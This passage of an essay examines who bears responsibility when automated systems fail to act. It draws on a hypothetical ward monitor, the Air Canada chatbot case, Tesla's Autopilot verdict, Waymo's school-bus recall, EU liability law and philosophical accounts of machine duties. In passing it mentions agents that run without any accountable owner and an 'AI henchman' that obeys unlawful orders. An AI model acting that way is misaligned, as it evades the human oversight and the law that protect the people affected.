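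In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to shift responsibility to its customer and its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy, given on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page and that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

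The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. He awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rather than one that failed to answer. But Rivers applied ordinary negligence law and did not have to decide what a chatbot is.

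### Who drives when the driver is a machine

Lawmakers have gone furthest in assigning roles for automated driving. Many of them use the vocabulary of J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. It then asks who does each of these, and who takes over if the system cannot continue. Three of its six levels matter most here:

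- **Level 2.** The system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road and respond to hazards.
- **Level 3.** The system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a "fallback-ready user" must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4.** The system does all the driving under certain conditions and brings the car to safety by itself if something goes wrong, so everyone inside can be a passenger.

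The Level 3 user is in a position similar to the nurse's. He is allowed to stop watching the road because the car is supposed to alert him, so if it doesn't, he has not failed in his role. The standard makes an exception for failures he could hardly miss, such as a broken suspension part he can feel.

SAE describes the levels as technical rather than legal, so they do not settle who is liable. They also depend on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A manufacturer that designs and labels a system as Level 2 leaves the driver to notice hazards, and may later blame that driver.

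Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use these levels. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She commits no offence if the car drives itself through a red light, but she must keep it insured and take over when it gives her proper notice. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys with no user-in-charge. The regulator can fine the companies, and those that hide safety information can be prosecuted. Under a 2018 Act, injured people claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act left much of the detail to later regulations,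 and the government aimed to have the whole system running in 2027.

American states have their own rules. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic law purposes, whether or not the owner is in the car. This is simple for a robotaxi company, but less so for someone who buys a self-driving car and has no influence over its software. In California, police used to have no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

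### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped while children cross. Some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall to correct this with a software update, which it said it had installed on every affected vehicle the month before.

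The update does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March. NHTSA has yet to decide whether the update was inadequate or what caused the later incidents.

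These cars have no driver who should have braked. Waymo developed the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so the duty seems to fall on Waymo. It also can no longer claim that the problem was unforeseeable. The first robotaxi to pass a school bus may have been a surprise, but a company that has issued a recall for a fault knows it has to check whether the remedy works. NHTSA can pursue this before any child is hurt, whereas a negligence claim for injury can only be brought after someone is hurt.

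### Benavides v. Tesla

When someone is in the driver's seat, a manufacturer has a stronger argument that the failure was the driver's. A jury had to consider that argument after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He had pressed the accelerator, which raised his speed to 62 miles per hour and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn him about them or apply the emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring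 Dillon Angulo.

If fault depended only on whose job it was, this case would have been easy, because McGee admitted that noticing the stop sign and reacting was his job, not the car's. Tesla had told drivers so repeatedly in the owner's manual. It also argued that its emergency brakes were designed to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. On that account, the brakes, like the ward monitor with the high threshold, met their specification even though they failed to act.

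The plaintiffs challenged the design instead. The manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and similar roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. In three months of ownership, he had triggered 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict him.

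Judge Beth Bloom allowed the design claim to go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's responsibility for driving safely did not necessarily make him the only person responsible, because an injury can have several substantial causes. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes. Someone with that belief could accept that he was in charge and still rely on the car to step in.

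In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the full compensation was $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the victims separately, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

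The victims' status as bystanders mattered a great deal. Marquette University Law School points out that, with the same division of fault, a driver who sued Tesla over his own injuries would get nothing in most states. The driver's failure in his role can therefore bar his own claim while only reducing what the manufacturer owes to others.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, a group of business associations argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that Tesla is being punished for not adding more safety features to a car that already had some, and that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from developing these features.

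Their argument is strongest for the brakes, because a car that brakes for every object beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The argument is much less convincing as a defence of letting Autopilot run on a road where the manual told drivers not to use its steering function. Tesla knew about that danger and could have designed the system not to engage there, but chose to warn drivers instead. The plaintiffs' case is weaker on causation, since their own expert conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

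### Paying for defective software in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, without proof of negligence. The new directive also expressly covers software, including AI systems, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

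A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as the ward monitor's is, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. These rules make it harder for a manufacturer to defend a silent alarm on the grounds that it met its specification.

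The directive also addresses several of the makers' replies. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. If a case is so technically complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. A manufacturer owes no less when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. After a crash like the one in Key Largo, injured bystanders in Europe could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to recover the driver's share from him. The bystanders would not get punitive damages under the directive.

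The directive does not resolve every version of the ward case. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. If the learned model's weakness was undiscoverable, the patient may still get nothing. The hospital is mostly outside the directive, unless it substantially modified the monitor. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue the users of AI systems for negligence, but abandoned it in 2025, so claims against a hospital still depend on national law.

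### Bills before the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI systems, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it became law, courts might have to decide whether a model's failure to do its job counts as an action.

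## Whether a role gives the component obligations

The argument for holding the hospital answerable assumed that a machine cannot owe patients anything. Some philosophers and lawyers reject this assumption, at least for machines that hold a role. The dispute shows in the sentence "The monitor ought to have paged the nurse," which the family, the nurse and the maker's engineers would probably all accept. If a human watcher had sat by the bed, "she ought to have called the nurse" would mean that she had an obligation and failed to meet it. It is much less clear what the sentence means for a monitor.

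### Clocks that ought to chime

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished two kinds of "ought" in a 1969 paper, *Language as Thought and as Communication*. An ought-to-do is a rule about what someone should do in certain circumstances, and they can follow it only if they can recognise those circumstances. An ought-to-be is a rule about how something should be. For example, clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, and a clock can satisfy this rule without understanding what an hour is.

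Sellars thought that an ought-to-be implies an ought-to-do for people. If a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, then, other things being equal, people ought to make sure they do where possible. A church clock that stays silent falls short of a standard, but if anyone has failed in an obligation, it is the person who should have wound it.

Giromini (2023) observes in *Deberes de ser* that philosophers mostly discuss ought-to-bes in connection with language. Sellars needed them there because a child cannot learn to speak by obeying rules about words that she cannot yet understand. Adults instead train her until her responses are as they ought to be. She understands the rules only later, when she can follow them deliberately and teach them to others.

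The distinction lets us say that the ward's monitor ought to have paged when the patient's oxygen fell dangerously, without giving the monitor a duty. In the threshold and sensor variants, someone at the maker or the hospital ought to have made sure that it would page. The learned-model variant may differ because of Sellars's proviso about what is possible. If no one could have foreseen the pattern that the model missed, the hospital could be right that no one failed to do anything they ought to have done, and the family would still be right that the monitor should have paged.

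Sellars's distinction implies that people ought to keep the monitor up to standard, but we still need roles to determine which people. It also does not prove that a machine can fall *only* under an ought-to-be. A human watcher falls under both kinds of rule, and the child in Sellars's account moves from one to the other as she learns. Someone who believes machines can have obligations will say that a sufficiently capable machine could make the same move, or that it can have modest obligations without making it.

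### Vacek's role responsibility

Daniela Vacek, a philosopher at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, argues in a 2025 paper that an AI system can literally be responsible. Companies that advertise "responsible AI" usually mean that the people who build and run it behave responsibly. OwnYourAI's *Responsible artificial intelligence?*, a software vendor's summary of her paper, traces the argument to Hart's idea of role responsibility. Vacek extends the idea to children, guide dogs and companies, which can hold roles without being full moral agents. In her view, an AI system can also hold a role if it has enough autonomous agency for it, even if it isn't a moral person and didn't volunteer.

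She derives the responsibilities of an AI system from those of a human in the same role:

1. List the responsibilities, *R*, that a human has in the role.
2. Remove the ones that an AI system cannot attain, *Rh*.
3. Add desirable responsibilities, *Ra*, that an AI system in particular can attain.

The AI system is responsible for *R − Rh + Ra*. A human night watcher should track the patient's oxygen, call the nurse if it falls, notice if the patient looks grey, and comfort him if he wakes up frightened. A monitor with only a finger sensor would not have the last two responsibilities (*Rh*), but it would have others that nobody could reasonably demand of a person (*Ra*), such as taking a reading every second until morning.

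This is a sensible way to define a machine's duties, but taking a task off the monitor's list doesn't assign it to anyone else. The patient still needs someone to notice that he looks grey. Vacek's framework is supposed to prevent duties from getting lost as AI takes over human roles. For that, a hospital would have to assign everything in *Rh* to a named person.

It is also unclear what "cannot attain" means. The learned model could not recognise this patient's pattern. If the hospital subtracts everything the actual device cannot do from the monitor's responsibilities, then recognising the pattern was never one of them, and the monitor did not fail. Worse, a badly made monitor would have fewer responsibilities than a good one and so would hardly ever fall short. The hospital could instead subtract only what a reasonably well-made monitor could not do, but that standard depends on what the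 makers could have achieved, so the inquiry is about the makers again.

Vacek's examples of role-holders also differ in ways that matter after a failure. A company can explain itself, change its practices and pay compensation. A child whose job is to feed the rabbit can give some sort of explanation, and her parents gave her the job partly so that she would learn to be responsible. When a guide dog walks its owner into the road, people ask about its training, as Sellars would have expected, and don't look to the dog for an explanation. The ward monitor is at best like the guide dog in this respect.

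Vacek claims that the machine has responsibilities, but she does not mean this to excuse people. In *Daniela Vacek*, a profile for the ESET Science Award, she describes AI as a collaborative project in which humans "remain key and responsible for the outcomes". The rest of the dispute is largely about whether assigning responsibilities to the machine as well adds anything.

### Obligations that a society can assign

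One can argue that a role gives a component obligations without settling what machines are. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society confers on an entity, often to solve a practical problem. The bundle contains the entity's responsibilities, which are what it owes others, and its rights, which are what others owe it. A society can confer one without the other. Edella Schlager and the political economist Elinor Ostrom had shown that communities split up property rights in this way, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. Leibo and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

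Their best example is a ship, which maritime law allows a claimant to sue directly because its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies. If no owner turns up to defend the case and satisfy the claim, a court can have the ship or its cargo seized and sold. The people who invented this procedure wanted a defendant that could not disappear, and none of them thought that ships were conscious.

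The ship has obligations to others, whereas the legal personhood of New Zealand's Whanganui River mainly concerns what people owe the river. The river became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of campaigning, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. A monitor that might have obligations to patients is more like the ship.

Leibo and colleagues would use the ship's procedure for AI agents that have no identifiable owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm, leaving nobody to sue. If the law treated the agent as a person for this purpose, a court could seize its working capital or order its software "arrested". The agent would first need what they call addressability, a stable identity through which others can find it, communicate with it and hold it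 to its obligations.

The proposal is much less useful for the ward monitor, which has an identifiable owner and maker and is not the long-running, adaptive kind of agent that Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind. Their test is whether an obligation would be useful, and by that test there seems to be no reason to give the monitor any. A court that seized the monitor could sell it only for its second-hand price. Suing a ship works because ships are worth a lot of money and have to come into port. An AI agent could have an empty account, so someone would have to require it to carry funds or insurance before suing it could help a victim.

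It may also be possible to prevent ownerless agents from operating. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that attaches every obligation to an existing legal person, a human or organisation that can hold rights and owe duties in law. An agent with unclear ownership could not register. If an agent lost contact with the person it acted for, its credentials would expire and every participating system would refuse to deal with it. Some agents would still operate outside the scheme, and the paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise them as persons.

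Cutting an agent off can also cause a failure to act. An agent that trades shares does less harm once it has lost its authority. But if an agent's credentials expire while it is watching a patient, the scheme causes the omission the ward was trying to avoid, unless it also calls in someone to take over.

Leibo and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whether the monitor really had an obligation, which will dissatisfy philosophers who want an answer to it. They ask whether a distinction makes a practical difference and discard it if it doesn't. This approach is hard to accept for human beings. Treating the night nurse as responsible for every missed page might be useful to a hospital, or even to the public, but it would be unjust to her. The worry is smaller with a machine. If the monitor has no interests, giving it obligations it cannot understand does not wrong it. But the patient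 and the family could lose out, because they may end up with a claim against the wrong defendant.

### Legal duties without legal rights

Under current law, the monitor cannot be a defendant. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI as property in law, which has no rights or duties and so incurs no direct liability. AI agents are not "agents" in the legal sense either. In common-law countries, an agent acts on behalf of another, the principal, and owes the principal duties such as loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally hold this position, although some lawyers see applying the rules as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for more autonomous systems. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman takes the opposite view, that agency law stops being useful just where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble.

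In their 2025 paper "Law-Following AI", Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines the proposal, calls this "legal actorship without legal personhood". Developers would build an agent to pursue its principal's interests only within the law and to refuse unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that serves its principal whether or not the orders are legal, and which many customers could want. Their scheme combines approval of an agent's design beforehand with sanctions afterwards.

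*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a company with AI agents instead of people and lets them work without human oversight. If the agents do something that would be a crime or a civil wrong for a human, the founder may be hard to hold liable. However the law classifies the agents, their behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it. Giving the agents legal duties would at least let courts, regulators and engineers describe what went wrong.

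A duty is also something to design for, but *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns against relying too much on design. The proposal borrows the idea that software can make unlawful conduct technically impossible, but a deep-learning system is not ordinary code, and nobody can reduce its behaviour to fixed rules. For example, the maker of the ward's learned model could have written "always page when the patient is in danger" at the top of the specification, and the model would still have missed this patient.

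Failures to act also raise a legal problem. "Refuse unlawful instructions" mostly prohibits actions, so an agent that does nothing will usually satisfy it, just as a bystander who does nothing usually commits no crime. A court could find that the ward monitor broke a legal duty only if the monitor had a positive duty to act, and Pittwood had one only because he had taken on the job of minding the gate. So if legislators want AI agents to have duties that cover omissions, they will have to attach those duties to roles. They will also have to decide how much care to expect from an AI agent in a given role. The same question arises when someone sues the agent's maker.

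### What a duty-bearer must be able to do

Opponents of all these proposals regard the monitor as a tool. They generally think that anything with a duty must be able to understand the reasons for it, answer for what it does, and recognize sanctions as sanctions and respond to them. Porter and colleagues base their own argument against AI moral agency on AI's inability to choose, but they note that philosophers have also denied it moral agency on the grounds that it lacks sentience, consciousness or understanding.

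Carissa Véliz argued in a 2021 paper that algorithms are like "moral zombies", which behave as a moral agent would but feel nothing. Because they cannot feel, she thinks, they cannot understand why pain matters, and so they cannot be moral agents. Seumas Miller draws on Kant to reach a similar conclusion about robots in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025). A robot can comply with a rule against killing by not killing anyone, he argues, but it cannot refrain *for the sake of* the rule, and it does not care about anyone, including itself. In this sense the monitor complied with its paging rule on hundreds of nights, but it never cared about the patients, either on those nights or on the night it failed.

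In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Mario Kropf suggests that the ability to answer has a subjective side, which consists of the actor's own reasons and justifications, and an objective side, which concerns whether others can make sense of what the actor did. A monitor with good records could do fairly well on the objective side, but it has no reasons or justifications of its own.

**Being open to sanction.** A hospital can switch a monitor off, retrain its model or throw it away, but this no more punishes the monitor than throwing away a faulty lamp punishes the lamp. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), which draws on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, argues that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large corporations, for anyone to persuade or deter them. It compares AI in an organisation to "muscles, sinews and ligaments"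 that make the organisation stronger, while responsibility stays with the people in it.

Companies seem to be a counterexample to the claim that having obligations requires feeling, since most people think a company can owe a duty and break one even though it feels nothing. Defenders of the tool view can reply that a company, unlike a monitor, has members through whom it understands reasons. Porter and colleagues take roughly this view of institutions, treating an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of the humans in it.

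These conditions rule out anything like the ward monitor, but they are harder to apply to a capable AI agent. Suppose the hospital replaces the monitor with an agent that reads the patients' notes, talks with the nurse and decides for itself when to page. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes the best current systems as able to reason well, plan thoroughly, cooperate reliably and reflect on moral questions, including questions about their own standing. It also argues that we should ask whether such systems are persons, and that we need not first agree on whether they feel anything. Véliz would reply that we should expect fluent remarks about suffering from a moral zombie too. Better monitors will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what it takes to understand a moral reason.

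Part of Miller's case depends on the current state of technology. He limits his claims to existing robots and argues, among other things, that important institutional decisions are often too unusual for machine learning to handle. His example is the decision to build and use the atomic bomb, which nobody could have predicted in detail from earlier bombs. But many roles require no such decisions, and an agent that plans and reasons well does not need a close precedent for everything it does. The argument that robots don't care is harder to answer because it does not depend on how intelligent they are.

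When an agent gives a justification for staying silent, engineers can at least test it. The agent might report that the patient's oxygen had dipped twice before and recovered, so it stayed silent to avoid waking him unnecessarily. Engineers could run it again without those earlier dips to see whether they affected its decision. If it would have stayed silent anyway, the dips were not what made the difference. Engineers could also check whether it behaves differently after a nurse explains what was wrong with its reasoning, and whether the change extends to other patients. An agent that passed such tests would meet much of the tool view's requirements about reasons and answers, though whether it cared about the patient would still be unknown.

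### Whether machine duties shelter the owner

A second argument for the tool view would hold even if an AI agent met every condition above. If the law lets an organisation say that its machine was responsible, the organisation has an incentive to say so. Air Canada tried this in the case about its chatbot, and failed only because the tribunal rejected the argument.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected in a paper that year that people harmed by an electronic person would have trouble holding it to account. In 2019 the expert group that advised the Commission on liability thought this legal status was unnecessary because existing people or organizations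 could bear the liability.

Pope Leo XIV gave the same warning to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He told them that machines are "tools, not persons", and that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity" (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also gave a reason unrelated to liability, which is that AI systems have no body and feel neither joy nor pain (Perfil, *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA*, 2026).

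The monitor on the ward could become the faceless entity. The hospital could register it as a legal person with a small fund. If the family then won its case, but the fund covered only a tenth of the patient's care and the law treated the monitor as the only wrongdoer, the family would get only that tenth. Roman law had a somewhat similar arrangement. A slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund that the master had set aside, and people who dealt with the slave could often recover no more than the fund was worth.

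But whether the owner is sheltered depends on the rule about who else is liable. A legislature could give an AI agent duties and keep its owner fully liable for breaches, as employers are for the negligence of their staff. The agent's duty would then help the family, because its breach would be the wrong that vicarious liability requires. Vacek and the Pope need not disagree about this. The warning applies to proposals that *replace* human responsibility, and it is strongest where the machine would have its own assets and its owner would not be liable beyond them. It is a weaker objection to a description of the monitor's role that leaves everyone else's duties unchanged, although a hospital's lawyers might still try to use the wording in its defence.

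### The team as the one that failed

The nurse and the monitor watched the patient together, so the obligation to notice may have belonged to their team rather than to the monitor or any one person.

Whether a person and a machine can do something together depends on what counts as joint action, which Miller defines precisely. When two people carry a piano to a truck, each intentionally does his part because he believes that the other is doing his. Both have the same end, which neither could achieve alone, and both know all of this about each other. Robots can move a piano too, but Miller thinks that they have programmed functions rather than beliefs, intentions and ends. He therefore calls what robots do together a "joint doing". If a person and a robot carry the piano, a human action and a robotic doing combine to produce one result.

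That describes the ward well. The nurse's end was to keep the patient safe, and the monitor's function was to page her. On this account the two worked together without forming a collective agent, and Miller doubts that a group mind of humans and robots is even intelligible. Porter and colleagues are less dismissive. They say their framework might one day need separate categories for human-AI teams and for swarms of AI systems, but for now they would build such categories out of the individuals, institutions and AI systems it already includes.

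Other philosophers focus more on the team. In a 2018 paper on human-robot collaboration, Sven Nyholm accepted that automated cars and weapons have a kind of agency. But he argued that they exercise it in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage what happens, and that we should look for responsibility among those people. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot would not be responsible even if it had every capacity of a moral agent, because its makers would have given it its values in a way that undermines its autonomy. They also discussed hybrid agents, which are made up of humans and robots. If such a group can be responsible as a whole, a robot may be part of a responsible agent without being responsible itself.

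In the ward case, it is hard to say which group would have the duty. The nurse and the monitor have no procedure for making decisions together. They can't adopt a new policy, review a mistake or agree that one of them should do more. If Collins is right that a group needs such a procedure to have duties, the pair had no duties as a group. The hospital does have one, and the monitor is part of how it looks after patients. But then the hospital was the group that had a duty to watch the patient, as the previous view already held. Calling the monitor a member of the hospital rather than a piece of its equipment would not change what the hospital owed the patient.

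The idea is more convincing as a criticism of how people investigate. When the nurse and the monitor together fail to detect danger, an investigator who examines them separately may find that the nurse was not at fault and the monitor met its specification, and conclude that nothing went wrong. But the monitor may have sent pages in a form that the nurse could miss in a noisy ward, or each may have been reliable only when the other was. Such faults show up when someone tests the nurse and the monitor together. Fixing them is the hospital's job, since only the hospital can change how the two work together.

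### Who explains, who repairs, who pays

After the patient's death or injury, the family will want someone to explain what happened, someone to prevent a recurrence, and often someone to pay. Buddeberg, in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, draws a similar distinction between a duty to justify, a duty of care for one's tasks, and authorship with liability. If a view of the monitor's obligations is more than a choice of words, it should make some difference to these demands.

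| View | Who explains | Who repairs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor only fell short of a standard | The people who should have kept it up to standard | The same people | The maker or the hospital, under ordinary law |
| The monitor had role responsibilities | The people who gave it the role | The same people, who may also have to redesign the role | No change |
| A society can assign it obligations where useful | Whoever appears for it, as an owner may for a ship | A court could have its software stopped | A fund or insurer attached to it, if there is one |
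| It had legal duties without rights | Its developer or deployer | The developer, who must make it comply | The developer or deployer, unless the law gives the machine assets |
| The team had the duty | The hospital, for the team | The hospital, which can reorganise the work | The hospital |

The column on explanation barely changes, because on every view the monitor can give the family only the explanation already available from its records. An AI agent might explain more, and a family may well want to question it. They would still want the hospital to explain why it relied on the agent, which was not the agent's decision.

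Role responsibility is most useful for repair. If the hospital has listed what the monitor was responsible for and what it could not do, staff can see whether the monitor failed at one of its own tasks or the task had been left to nobody. Sellars's distinction also helps with repair, because it leads staff to ask who should have made the monitor as it ought to be. Role language may also help prevent failures by AI agents, whether or not it is literally true, because telling an agent that something is its responsibility may change what it does.

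Neither Vacek's account nor Sellars's increases what the family can recover; only a change in the law could do that. A fund attached to the machine could help in the learned-model variant, where the maker may escape liability because no one could have discovered the defect. But a legislature could require makers or hospitals to contribute to a fund even if the machine has no duties, and the family would not have to show that a monitor had wronged them.

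### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement between Vacek and her critics is over the word "obligation". Miller distinguishes organisational roles, which are only sets of tasks, from institutional roles such as doctor or police officer, which carry moral rights and duties. He accepts that robots can fill simple organisational roles, like moving furniture around a warehouse, and that they could take over some human roles if those were adjusted to leave out their moral side. This adjustment is very close to Vacek's subtraction. Given the same human watcher, he and Vacek might write nearly identical job descriptions for the monitor. Vacek would call the contents responsibilities, Miller would call them functions, and Porter and colleagues would call them tasks, but the nurse could work with any of the three descriptions.

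One way to test whether the word "obligation" matters is to rewrite the sentence without it. "The ward monitor had an obligation to page" can become "the hospital relied on the ward monitor to page, and it was supposed to do so" without losing anything the family cares about. But describing a human watcher who fell asleep only as a component that was supposed to page would leave out that she could feel guilty, apologise and resent an unfair accusation, and that the family could forgive her.

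Three disagreements remain even when the wording changes. People who think an AI agent could understand a moral reason without feeling anything disagree with Véliz about minds. Supporters of assigned legal duties disagree with the Pope and Bryson about what companies would do with those duties. That depends on how lawmakers write the liability rules and is partly a matter of prediction. Leibo and colleagues cite Bryson for the idea that society chooses the status of AI, so here the two sides differ mainly about which choice would serve people better.

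The remaining disagreement is about what happens to a human duty when a machine takes over the corresponding task. If the agent that replaced the monitor could grasp reasons and answer for itself, a hospital might argue that it had given the job of watching patients to a competent colleague, who could be trusted as members of a large organisation normally trust each other. That argument would excuse the nurse from checking on every patient herself, but the managers would still owe it to the patients to find out how often the agent fails, as they would with a human colleague.

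## Calculating who could have prevented the harm

Assigning responsibility by role causes many problems when a machine holds one of the roles. Computer scientists and engineers have tried instead to calculate responsibility from facts about who could have prevented the outcome. Their methods require a precise account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently, so this section adds two versions of the ward case in which the monitor and the nurse both fail.

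In the back-up version, a page from the monitor would have brought an emergency team in time to save the patient. The nurse would also have found him in time if she had made her two o'clock round. But the monitor sent no page, and the nurse skipped the round.

In the relay version, pages go only to the nurse's own pager, which she had left switched off. The patient needed a page to be sent and the pager to be on, and neither happened.

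### Degrees of responsibility

Under the simplest test of causation, a failure to act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without that failure. By this test, the monitor and the nurse both caused the harm in the back-up version, because either could have prevented it alone. In the relay version neither did, because the monitor sent no page and the pager was dead, so correcting only one failure would not have prevented the harm.

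Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by allowing other facts to change too. Roughly, an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of changes to the situation. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes needed. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result alone. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

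In the back-up version of the ward case, the monitor scores 1 because a page would have saved the patient with nothing else changed. The nurse also scores 1. In the relay version, one other thing has to change before either omission matters, so k is 1 and the monitor and the nurse each score 1/2.

These scores need not add up to a fixed total, and they give odd results if we treat them as amounts of blame. If a rescue required ten steps, each assigned to a different person, and all ten people failed to act, each would score only 1/10. Yet each neglected a duty as completely as someone who was the only one to fail.

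The scores are easier to defend as a description of how a system is built. When the monitor and the nurse both do their jobs, the scores swap, so each gets 1/2 for the rescue in the back-up version and 1 in the relay version. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. If a component scores 1 for keeping a patient safe, the patient has no protection when that component fails.

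Chockler and Halpern also define a person's degree of blame as her degree of responsibility averaged over the situations she thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and each knows that exactly one rifle is loaded and thinks it equally likely to be any of the ten. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

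The same calculation applies to the nurse who skipped her round. If she thought there was one chance in a hundred that the patient would deteriorate without a page, her degree of blame is 1/100. If she should have read a notice that put the chance at one in ten, her degree of blame relative to what she should have known is 1/10. The formula works with either number, so a court would need other grounds for choosing between them.

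### Whether anyone could have guaranteed a rescue

A stricter test, used in Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), holds an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao base this test on a principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a person is morally responsible "only if he could have done otherwise".

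The principle of alternate possibilities gives Naumov and Tao's account less support than it appears to. Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 in order to argue against it. It also makes the ability to do otherwise a requirement for responsibility, whereas Naumov and Tao treat that ability as sufficient.

In the back-up version, the monitor and the nurse each had a sure way to save the patient, so both are responsible. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility. In the relay version, neither could be sure of saving the patient, because the other might fail, so nobody is responsible. This responsibility gap, unlike Matthias's, comes from how the work is divided and doesn't depend on anyone being unable to foresee the harm.

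Naumov and Tao illustrate the gap with American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and then two officers must turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the country is attacked and the missiles are not launched, no one is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because none of the three could have launched them alone. The procedure was designed to make launching difficult, and this also creates a responsibility gap for failures to launch.

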